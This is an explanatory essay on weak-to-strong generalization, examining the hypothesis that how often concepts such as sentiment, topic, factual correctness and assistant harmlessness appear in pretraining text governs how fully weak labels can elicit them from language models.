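# Pretraining text statistics and which traits weak labels can elicit from language models

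## The hypothesis and the experiments that prompted it

Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT by training a large language model in stages. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in web pages, books, code and forum threads. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that human raters score highly.

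Human raters make mistakes, and they will make more as models take on work that few people can check. Researchers study this problem with weak labels, which are training labels from a supervisor that is less capable than the model being trained and gets some labels wrong. A strong model trained on weak labels ends up nearly as good on some tasks as if every label had been right, but barely better than its supervisor on others. The question is why weak labels bring out some of a strong model's abilities almost fully and others hardly at all.

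One hypothesis is that how easily weak labels elicit a concept depends on the pretraining text. Reviews appear beside star ratings, news stories appear under section headings, and wrong answers on forums attract corrections. A model that learns to predict such pages gets something close to labels for sentiment, topic and factual correctness. Until a few years ago, the web had almost no pages on which an AI assistant politely declines a dangerous request. If the hypothesis is right, sentiment, topic and factual correctness should be easy to elicit with weak labels, and the norms of AI assistants should be harder.

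The comparison is between capability traits and safety traits. A capability trait shows up as task success, such as classifying sentiment or answering a science question correctly. A safety trait concerns conduct, such as honesty, harmlessness or declining dangerous requests. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a model can judge quite accurately whether an answer would hurt someone and still give it when a user asks.

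### A weak supervisor and a strong student

The question took its present form in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. The team, at OpenAI, moved the problem down a size. A small model took the place of the human supervisor, and a much larger one, up to GPT-4 itself, took the place of the superhuman model. For each task they ran three rounds of training:

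1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for half of the data, then had it label the other half. Its predictions, errors included, became the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

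All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family. They shared a pretraining dataset and general architecture, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Using base models matters for the hypothesis because none of the students had been through post-training, so whatever they already represented about sentiment or about good assistant answers came from predicting text.

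Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization when a student outperforms the supervisor that labeled its data. It is not obvious that this should ever happen, because the training objective rewards the student for reproducing the weak labels, including the mistakes, and with unlimited data it presumably would. But they had reason to expect the student to do better, because a model that can write complicated code should already represent, in some form, whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the many things the model represents is the one the supervisor wants, rather than teach the task.

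Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

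PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. If the supervisor scores 62% and the ceiling is 70%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.125, which makes PGR unstable when the gap is small. If people disagree about the right answer, the ceiling is well below 100% and there is less of a gap to recover. Both points apply to reward modeling, the task on which the students did worst.

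### Results on language, chess and reward modeling

The students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, across nearly all combinations of model sizes. How far they beat them depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 standard language datasets, covering sentiment, science questions, reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and ethics. The team turned each one into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of both answers, so that guessing scores 50%. Students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when their supervisors were very weak and many orders of magnitude smaller. The share recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both supervisor and student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

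A change to the training objective did much more. Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes the student whenever it departs from the weak label. The team added a second term, the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even where the supervisor disagrees:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f_t(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's predicted probability for example $x$, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction converted to 0 or 1, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a mismatch between predicted probabilities. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training. For the largest students it reaches 0.75, so three quarters of the training target is then the student's own 0-or-1 prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method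 raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Amplifying the student's own leaning can only help if that leaning is mostly right. Given the jump on the language tasks, the base model must have been close to the intended concept there after fairly little training on bad labels. The method also builds in the knowledge that the classes are balanced, because its rounding threshold puts exactly half of each batch on either side. The team found that this made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets.

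Results were mixed on chess puzzles, where the task was to predict the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the language result. Results improved when training went up in several small steps, with each model labeling data for the next size up. In some cases, fine-tuning a large student on a very weak supervisor's labels made it perform worse than it had before.

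A reward model predicts which of two assistant answers a human rater will prefer, and developers use its scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. Results on this task were poor. On the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Extra next-token training on the same conversations, without the ratings, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

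### Why the reward-modeling score is not a safety score

I don't think these results support the conclusion that weak labels work for capabilities but fail for the values of an assistant, though they can seem to when compared. The first problem with that conclusion is what a preference label contains.

OpenAI's dataset is a proprietary mixture of several collections, so outsiders cannot examine its contents. Public preference data give some idea of what such a mixture contains. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined seven feedback datasets with a method that finds recurring differences between paired answers, describes them in words, and estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. Much of what it found is unrelated to safety. For example, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19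 percentage points on LMArena, a site where users vote between answers from two models.

When safety does affect preferences, the direction of the effect differs between datasets. In HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons made for training helpful and harmless assistants, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered the win rate by 14 points. On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which personality traits annotators reward, similarly found that votes in general arena data did not noticeably favor less harmful answers or answers with ethical considerations. A reward model fitted to a blend of such datasets learns preferences about formatting, directness, tone, helpfulness and harmlessness, though the harmlessness preferences may partly cancel out. A PGR of 10% on that blend could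 come from any of these preferences.

Preference data are also noisy. Movva and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model as a best case, and it reached an average AUC of 0.766, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the OpenAI experiments, the plotted accuracies for reward modeling all lie between about 60% and 72%, so the gap was already narrow. The main comparison for reward modeling also used a student at the level of GPT-3.5, while those for language and chess used GPT-4.

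The tasks on the other side of the comparison are also mixed. Four of the 22 language datasets come from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments. One is about whether an excuse is valid, and another is about whether a statement is just. If moral concepts were hard to elicit with weak labels, results on these four should be worse than on the two sentiment datasets. Readers can't check this, because the team replaced the dataset names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. Chess is clearly a capability, yet weak supervision worked about as badly for it as for reward modeling.

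Later work shows that the 10% figure also depends on the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set up an open version of the problem, in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervises a 4-billion-parameter base model on public chat-preference data. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. So weak labels can, in principle, elicit human preferences over chat answers.

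The same project tested the agents' best method on two capability tasks, checking mathematics and checking code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports scores of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. The code score was about double that of the best human-tuned method, which puts the human-tuned score close to the 0.23 for chat preferences. In this setup, at least, judging whether code is correct was no easier to elicit than judging which answer people like. The researchers had built the datasets to resist shortcuts and memorization, which may have removed some of the advantage that correctness usually has.

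One of the agents' stronger methods did less well on a production model. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with internal data on chat helpfulness, and the half-point gain was within the noise. The method uses the base model's own preference between two answers to correct weak labels, and on these comparisons that preference was too faint to correct much. The team suspect that their way of eliciting the preference was too crude. We would also expect a faint preference if the concept of helpfulness were not very prominent in the base model, and the trial can't distinguish between the two explanations.

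### The hypothesis in four premises

Burns and colleagues ended with a list of open problems that included "What makes a concept easy or hard to elicit?" They then asked for a good definition of salience, their word for how prominent a concept is inside a model. In the conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) guessed that the bad result arose because base models may not naturally or saliently represent the comparison of two assistant answers.

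The hypothesis takes that guess one step further back, to the text. It has four premises:

1. Ordinary text implicitly labels some concepts. An implicit label is information that reveals a property of nearby text without anyone having annotated it, as a star rating does for a review.
2. Frequent labeling makes a concept salient. The higher its prevalence (how often the concept, or text that reveals it, occurs in the corpus), the more readily the model uses it to explain new examples when several concepts would fit.
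3. Weak labels elicit salient concepts best. Faulty labels fit several rules about equally well, and the student settles on the rule it already uses most readily.
4. Harmlessness and refusal, as AI assistants practice them, are rare and recent in pretraining text.

If all four hold, weak labels should recover less of the gap for assistant-style harmlessness than for sentiment, topic or correctness. The 2023 experiments bear directly on only the last link in this chain, from weak labels to performance. Every model in them had the same pretraining data, so the results don't show what effect a different corpus would have had. Burns and colleagues worried that human-written text already contains supervision for many of their tasks, which might make elicitation artificially easy. Under the hypothesis, this supervision explains how well weak labels elicit a trait.

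Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Implicit labels might be plentiful but unreliable, since a lot of text contains confident errors that nobody corrects. Salience might stop increasing with frequency early on, so that a concept that appears a million times would be no more salient than one that appears ten thousand times. Salience might also matter less than the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, because if those mistakes follow a simple pattern, the student can learn the pattern however salient the right concept is.

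The premise about rarity seems to me the most open to doubt. It concerns refusals by AI assistants, but a model might learn most of what it needs from much older writing about harm. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a hint of this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open models. Students from the earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor, while later ones succeeded, on both harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons. One of the two models, Pythia, was trained on a corpus assembled in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. But the study included no sentiment or topic task, so it leaves open whether harmlessness was elicited less fully than sentiment or topic would have been.

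The remedy depends on which premise fails. If the first three hold and assistant norms are scarce, developers can add text that illustrates those norms before supervision starts. If frequency has little effect on salience, the extra text would be wasted, and developers should instead improve the labels or the methods for training on bad ones.

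## How predicting text teaches sentiment, topic and correctness

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It then receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Measured in bits, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 2 bits for 25%, and almost nothing for a near certainty. Researchers call the average penalty the loss, and pretraining adjusts the model only to reduce it.

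Sentiment appears nowhere in this procedure. But take a product review that has reached the words "my sister", where the next word will be either "loved" or "hated". If the two are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Now suppose the reviewer has already praised the fabric and the fit, and that 95% of reviewers who do so go on to write "loved". For a model that has picked up the sentiment, the remaining uncertainty is

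$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

so tracking the sentiment saves about 0.71 bits on this one word.

To predict the later words of a review more accurately, the model has to infer the reviewer's opinion from the earlier words, carry it forward, and adjust the odds of the later ones. After each batch of text, training changes the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss, which strengthens any internal computation that helps with this, even one that works badly at first. The reviewer's opinion changes the odds of many words and phrases, such as "refund", "sadly" and "buy again". The model can use one internal variable for all of them, which takes up far less of the network than a separate rule for every pair of words.

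Any word that depends on the writer's opinion, not just a star rating, is therefore an implicit, partial label for the words around it. The argument also applies outside reviews. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) makes the same case for emotions, since a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

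### Frequency times bits

How much a concept is worth to training depends on how often it helps and how much it helps each time:

$$\text{value} = \text{share of tokens where the concept helps} \times \text{bits saved on each}$$

The following figures are assumptions, chosen only to show the scale. Suppose that knowing the sentiment of a text saves 0.5 bits on one token in 200, an average of 0.0025 bits per token of training text. Suppose also that knowing how AI assistants word a refusal saves 5 bits on one token in 10 million, an average of 0.0000005 bits per token. Sentiment then saves 5,000 times as many bits over the whole training text, even though the refusal concept saves ten times as many on each token where it applies.

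In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat a model's knowledge as a list of separate skills. If skill $k$ helps on a share $p_k$ of samples, and learning it lowers the loss on those samples from $b_k$ to $a_k$, then it lowers the average loss by $p_k(b_k - a_k)$. They conjecture that well-trained networks first learn the skills that lower the average loss most. To test this, they trained small networks on 500 puzzles of equal difficulty, each needing its own computation, and made some puzzles much more common than others. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, most common first.

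Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on real text and found that predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes rather than at one, which suggests that most tokens draw on several skills at once. This makes the value of any one concept hard to isolate. If a model already tracks whether a writer is angry, also tracking negative sentiment saves few additional bits, so a concept's value has to be measured by the bits it saves beyond what the model already tracks.

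The formula also leaves out difficulty. A concept can be valuable and still be learned late because the network needs other knowledge first, as with correctness. The frequency also depends on how broadly the concept is defined. If ordinary writing about harm also helps a model predict refusals, a frequency of one token in 10 million is much too low.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known case of a concept emerging from prediction alone comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The summary consisted of 4,096 numbers, called units. They trained the network only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character, and gave it no sentiment labels.

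The researchers then froze the network and used labeled reviews to fit a simple classifier to its units, with an L1 penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units toward zero. The classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them followed sentiment almost by itself. A cutoff on this single unit sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text, the network wrote reviews of the corresponding kind, though some of the negative ones still contained a cheerful sentence.

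On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier scored 91.8% against a previous best of 90.2%. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the work, reports that just 11 labeled sentences were enough to match an established neural classifier trained on 6,920, and 232 were enough to match the previous best system. Unlike weak labels, these labels were correct, but like weak labels, they only had to identify something the network already represented.

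The network's advantage was smaller on text other than product reviews. On Yelp reviews, its accuracy leveled off after about ten labeled examples and rose by just over a point as the number of labels grew 10,000-fold. Radford and colleagues suggested that Yelp reviewers care about hospitality and atmosphere, which don't come up in product reviews. On a test of opinion phrases that weren't drawn from reviews, the network scored 88.5%, below the 93.3% of a system trained for such tasks, and it did badly at judging how closely two image captions were related. The team concluded that what a network represents depends heavily on its training data, and that a model trained on novels could not be expected to encode the exact sentiment of a review. This fits the hypothesis well, but they trained on only one corpus, so they did not test what a different one would produce.

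They were wrong to think that the one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted the unit and retrained the classifier on the other 4,095. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.76% to 91.87% on the Stanford sentences and from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB. Classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the sentiment neuron on its own. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence cut accuracy to 52%, about the level of guessing, because the classifier read the units only after the last character. Averaging the units over the whole sentence kept accuracy at 89%.

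Sentiment information was spread so widely through the network that a random handful of units was enough to recover it. This redundancy matters less for the question of what prediction teaches than for the claim about a single sentiment neuron. The fragility is a greater concern, because a network can appear to represent the sentiment of a whole review when its activity mostly reflects the last few words.

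### Sentiment in transformers

Current language models are transformers, which can use every earlier token directly instead of relying on one running summary. Researchers usually study them by looking for a direction, a weighted combination of many internal activations, rather than a single neuron. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which had trained on general text instead of reviews alone. They applied five methods to simple film reviews built from a template and found similar directions with each. One version, derived from only 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, also gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

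The direction affects what the models do. When the team removed it, the models lost 76% of their above-chance accuracy at classifying sentiment in the Stanford sentences. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must be storing a summary of the preceding clause there and using it later. The direction's activation also depends on context. In "Don't doubt it", the activation on "doubt" is negative in GPT-2's first layer and positive by the tenth, after the model has taken the negation into account.

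Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a similar direction without marking any text as positive or negative. Radwan averaged a model's activations over about 50 short passages for each of nine categories, such as anger, joy and a neutral baseline, then found the direction along which the nine averages differed most. That direction separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it ranked positive sentences above negative ones with an AUC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a classifier trained on 6,920 labels. Sentiment was therefore the largest difference between the model's average activations for these emotional passages, which is close to a definition of salience.

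Removing the direction lowered accuracy on the Stanford sentences by 37.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, to chance level, but by only 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing random directions of equal size lowered it by less than one point. The Llama model evidently has other ways to tell a good review from a bad one, much as the 2017 network did. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) measured the strength of an emotion signal along one direction. Switching off two to four neurons per layer removed most of that signal, and switching off up to 128 removed little more. This seems to conflict with the Llama result, but the experiment didn't test whether a new classifier could find the emotion elsewhere in the network.

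The newest models show much finer distinctions. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the activations along these directions changed too, so they reflect what a situation means and not only which words occur in it. But Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct have both been post-trained, which may have sharpened distinctions learned in pretraining, so the GPT-2 and Pythia results are better evidence about pretraining.

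### Topic

Topic works in the same way, but it helps with more words. Whether a page is about law or tennis changes the odds of nearly every noun and verb on it. "The court was" might continue with "adjourned" or with "resurfaced", and the sentences before usually settle which. *I Predict Therefore I Am* and similar theoretical work write this as a sum over hidden concepts $c$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

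The probability of the next token $y$ after text $x$ is the average of its probabilities under each concept, weighted by how likely each concept is given the text. Suppose, again with assumed figures, that "adjourned" has a probability of 20% on a legal page and 0.1% on a tennis page. A model that assigns the two topics equal probability gives the word about 10%. A model that assigns 90% probability to law gives it about 18%, which lowers its loss by 0.84 bits when the word appears.

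*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves, under strong assumptions, that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the representations learned by next-token prediction relate directly to the probabilities of the hidden concepts. The proof assumes that the preceding text affects the next token only through these concepts. Real text breaks this assumption whenever the next word completes a quotation or repeats a name. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a similar setup, in which a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next token and the preceding text reveals some of them.

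Topic models, a statistical technique from the early 2000s, provide older and simpler evidence that topic is easy to learn from text. As Radford and colleagues noted, these models find themes such as art or education just from which words tend to occur in the same documents. If word counts are enough, a language model should have little trouble learning topic. Section headings and web addresses also label the topic explicitly, though the text already reveals it.

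### Correctness

False sentences use the same kinds of words as true ones, so a reader has to know the capital of France to tell that "The capital of France is Rome" is false. A model therefore has to learn many facts before it can track whether a text is factually correct. Detecting a mistake must also make something later in the text easier to predict.

Agreement between documents is the most plentiful signal of correctness, but it mostly teaches a model individual facts. Thousands of pages name Paris as the capital of France, while wrong answers are rare and scattered. A model can minimize its loss on this text by giving Paris a high probability, without learning a general concept of correctness. Documents also repeat the same popular misconceptions, so agreement doesn't guarantee correctness.

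Corrections are a more direct signal. A faulty answer on a programming forum is more likely to draw "that doesn't work" than "thanks, solved", so a model can better predict the reply if it has already assessed the answer. A moderator's removal notice labels conduct in much the same way. Question-and-answer sites show votes beside each answer, and fact-checking sites print verdicts. Some of this information may never reach a model, because the software that converts web pages to plain text may drop vote counts along with the menus. Voters also reward answers for being quick or funny.

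Mistakes may also cluster by source. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that web text comes from sources of very different reliability. Reputable newspapers and health agencies are right about many subjects and write in similar ways, while conspiracy sites share other habits. A model can use these similarities to infer which group a text belongs to, then predict accurate claims from the first group and false claims from the second. Joshi and colleagues call a group's shared profile a persona.

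One study tested Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, predicted from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be true. It did better than chance but wasn't reliable, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74% by an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% by human judgment. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the automated score to 10%. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't raise the score, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

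Joshi and colleagues could not change Alpaca's training data, so they tested the link to pretraining by training small transformers from scratch on arithmetic equations, each labeled with the name of a made-up author. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. In one version of the data, some authors almost always used the true meanings and others almost never did. In the other, each author was right about different operators, so no group was consistently truthful. The model correctly extended a truthful author's behavior to an operator that author had never used only when it was trained on the first version. When trained on the second, it used the false meaning for the most truthful new author, because the author most similar to this one had been wrong about that operator.

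In the first version of the data, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of author it was imitating. The model had computed both answers and then selected one. If large models do the same, fine-tuning on weak labels only has to change which answer the model selects.

### How a truth direction emerges

Predicting text can teach a model about correctness even when authors have no recognizable style. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones. In its toy data, each example contains two statements, such as one about a country's capital and one about a person's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both are correct, and otherwise both are random.

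A model that ignores the first statement's accuracy has to hedge on the second and gives the correct answer a probability of about $\rho$. One that tracks accuracy can be certain in true examples and spread its bets evenly in false ones. It saves $\log_2(1/\rho)$ bits on each true example and $\log_2(1/(1-\rho))$ bits on each false one, if the number of possible answers is large. The average saving is

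$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The more reliable a corpus is, the less a model gains from learning to recognize errors, because the average gain again depends on both how often errors occur and how many bits are saved on each one. When half the examples are false, tracking truth saves one bit per example. When 1% are false, it saves 6.6 bits on each false example but only 0.08 bits per example on average.

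The timing in the experiments agreed with this. With 1% false examples, a one-layer transformer memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500. With fewer false examples the separation came later, and with none it did not appear in the fully trained models. The model compares answers by combining the one it has memorized for the first statement with the one in the text. If they match, they largely cancel and leave a small vector. A standard rescaling step magnifies what remains, which makes the next prediction more confident. If they don't match, the vector is larger and the next prediction is less confident.

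Large models behave in some of the ways this account predicts. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a factual statement made the correct completion about 4.5 times less likely than putting two true ones there. Pushing the activations along the direction from false to true tended to make the correct completion more likely again. Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through its pretraining. At step 3,000, the model completed 24% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for truth had an AUC of 0.587. By step 20,000 the figures were 66% and 0.754, and at the end they were 88% and 0.831. Accuracy and AUC rose more closely together than in the toy model, and the rescaling mechanism did not seem to be responsible.

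There is less evidence that errors cluster in real text. In MAVEN-FACT, a collection of annotated articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so if an article accurately reported that a planned strike didn't take place, the strike would be labeled false. The clustering of these labels is therefore weak evidence that mistaken claims cluster.

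### Truth or what is commonly said

In the toy data of Ravfogel and colleagues, the true answer is the one that appears most often with a given subject. Their tests on Llama and Pythia used simple facts, such as which language a person speaks, where the common answer is normally right. A model that tracked only whether a statement is typical could produce the same results.

TruthfulQA separates correctness from popularity better, because the popular answer to many of its questions is wrong. Alpaca's improvement there suggests that the model can draw on something other than popularity. That could still be something shallow, such as a tendency to answer "no", which is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption. Fine-tuning on false answers carried over to a second set of misconceptions much more clearly than fine-tuning on true answers did. It lowered the score from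 54% to 31%, while fine-tuning on true answers raised it only to 59%, well within the margin of error.

The arithmetic experiment suggests that models learn what a consistently reliable group of authors would write, rather than the majority view or truth as such. For most questions that people can check, this is close enough to correctness, and weak labels that point to it should work well. It helps less with questions that no reliable author has answered, and Burns and colleagues warned that knowledge beyond the human level could be harder to elicit for this reason.

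## How often something must appear before a model learns it

A concept's frequency, multiplied by the bits it saves, helps predict what a model learns first, but it doesn't predict how many examples are enough. Researchers have measured this best for facts, because a computer can search a corpus for the names in a fact. Their estimates range from a few hundred appearances to several thousand, depending on the model and the test of learning, and in one experiment 3,000 were not enough.

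### Early counts for numbers, trivia and obscure people

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on three open models trained on the Pile, a public corpus. They counted how often each number occurs there, then asked the models to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), got 35.9% of the products right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth, although even the rarer numbers occur in the corpus millions of times.

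The gap was smaller on easier tasks. GPT-J got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and with eight examples the model scored 99.6% with no gap. Frequency seems to matter less once a model has a rule that works for every number. But the study is correlational, and frequent numbers are often small or round, which also makes them easier to multiply.

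In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant pretraining documents. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that recognizes people and places under their various names. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned the pair and over 55% when about 10,000 did. Accuracy rose by an average of about ten points for each tenfold increase in documents, so even a corpus five times as large would add little.

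The two names have to appear together. Among questions whose names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either name alone had no correlation with accuracy. The counts are rough because a document can contain both names without answering the question. When the team read 300 of the matching documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

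People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. For a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every matching document (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. On questions that had lost many documents, it did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus. On questions that had lost only a few, it did about as badly as the other model. This is good evidence that the documents cause the learning, but the experiment compared all of the documents with none, so it can't show how many are enough.

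Counting names in a large corpus takes a lot of computation, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of Wikipedia articles instead. They wrote 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and tested ten models. The correlation between a subject's popularity and a correct answer was about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3. These correlations are low partly because they were calculated from individual answers, each either right or wrong, whereas Kandpal and colleagues averaged over hundreds of questions at a time.

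Larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Popularity made no difference to accuracy on questions about which country something is in, probably because the name often indicates the country.

A model can also use frequency as a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of the open model OLMo-2-13B. Mention counts and land areas correlate at 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model can therefore do fairly well at picking the larger of two countries by choosing the one mentioned more often, without having learned either area.

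### When a relation becomes linear

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines what frequency changes inside a model, which right answers alone don't show. It studies two OLMo models, whose developers published enough for outsiders to reconstruct the training batches in order. The team took 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, with 10,488 distinct subjects and answers. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for these terms and counted the training sequences that contained both the subject and the answer of each pair, at eight checkpoints from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. They left one relation, the continent a landmark is on, out of the analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

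They then tested whether the model gets from subject to answer in a simple way. Take the text "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the activations in a middle layer at the end of the musician's name, and let $o$ be the final activations, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. A linear relational embedding replaces all of them with one matrix and one offset:

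$$o \approx W s + b$$

The researchers estimated $W$ by measuring how small changes in $s$ change $o$ in eight examples of the relation, then averaging the results. The offset $b$ is an average over the same examples. If the same $W$ and $b$ also predict $o$ from $s$ for other musicians and instruments, the model represents the relation linearly.

The causality score tests this by intervention. The researchers use the embedding to edit the activations for Miles Davis so that the model should now answer "guitar", and the score is the share of such edits that work. A second score, faithfulness, is the share of subjects for which the embedding and the model give the same answer. Merullo and colleagues relied on it less because a barely trained model that gives one answer for every subject can score well on it.

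Merullo and colleagues found that a relation's causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often its subjects and answers occurred together, averaged over its pairs. The correlation was 0.66 with subject frequency alone and 0.59 with answer frequency alone. The researchers treated a score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear. The average score passed 0.9 at about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most exposure, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

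These thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so a relation with a mean of 1,000 could include a few pairs that occur 100,000 times and many that occur ten times. A model can also answer well far below the threshold. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Causality for that relation was 44%, so the model must have got many of its answers some other way.

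The team also trained a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, to estimate how often an answer occurs in the corpus from how linear its relation is in the model's representations. On relations that the forest had not been trained on, about 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, about 30 percentage points more than when it used only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy. On GPT-J, which was trained on a different corpus, 65% of estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for guessing the average every time.

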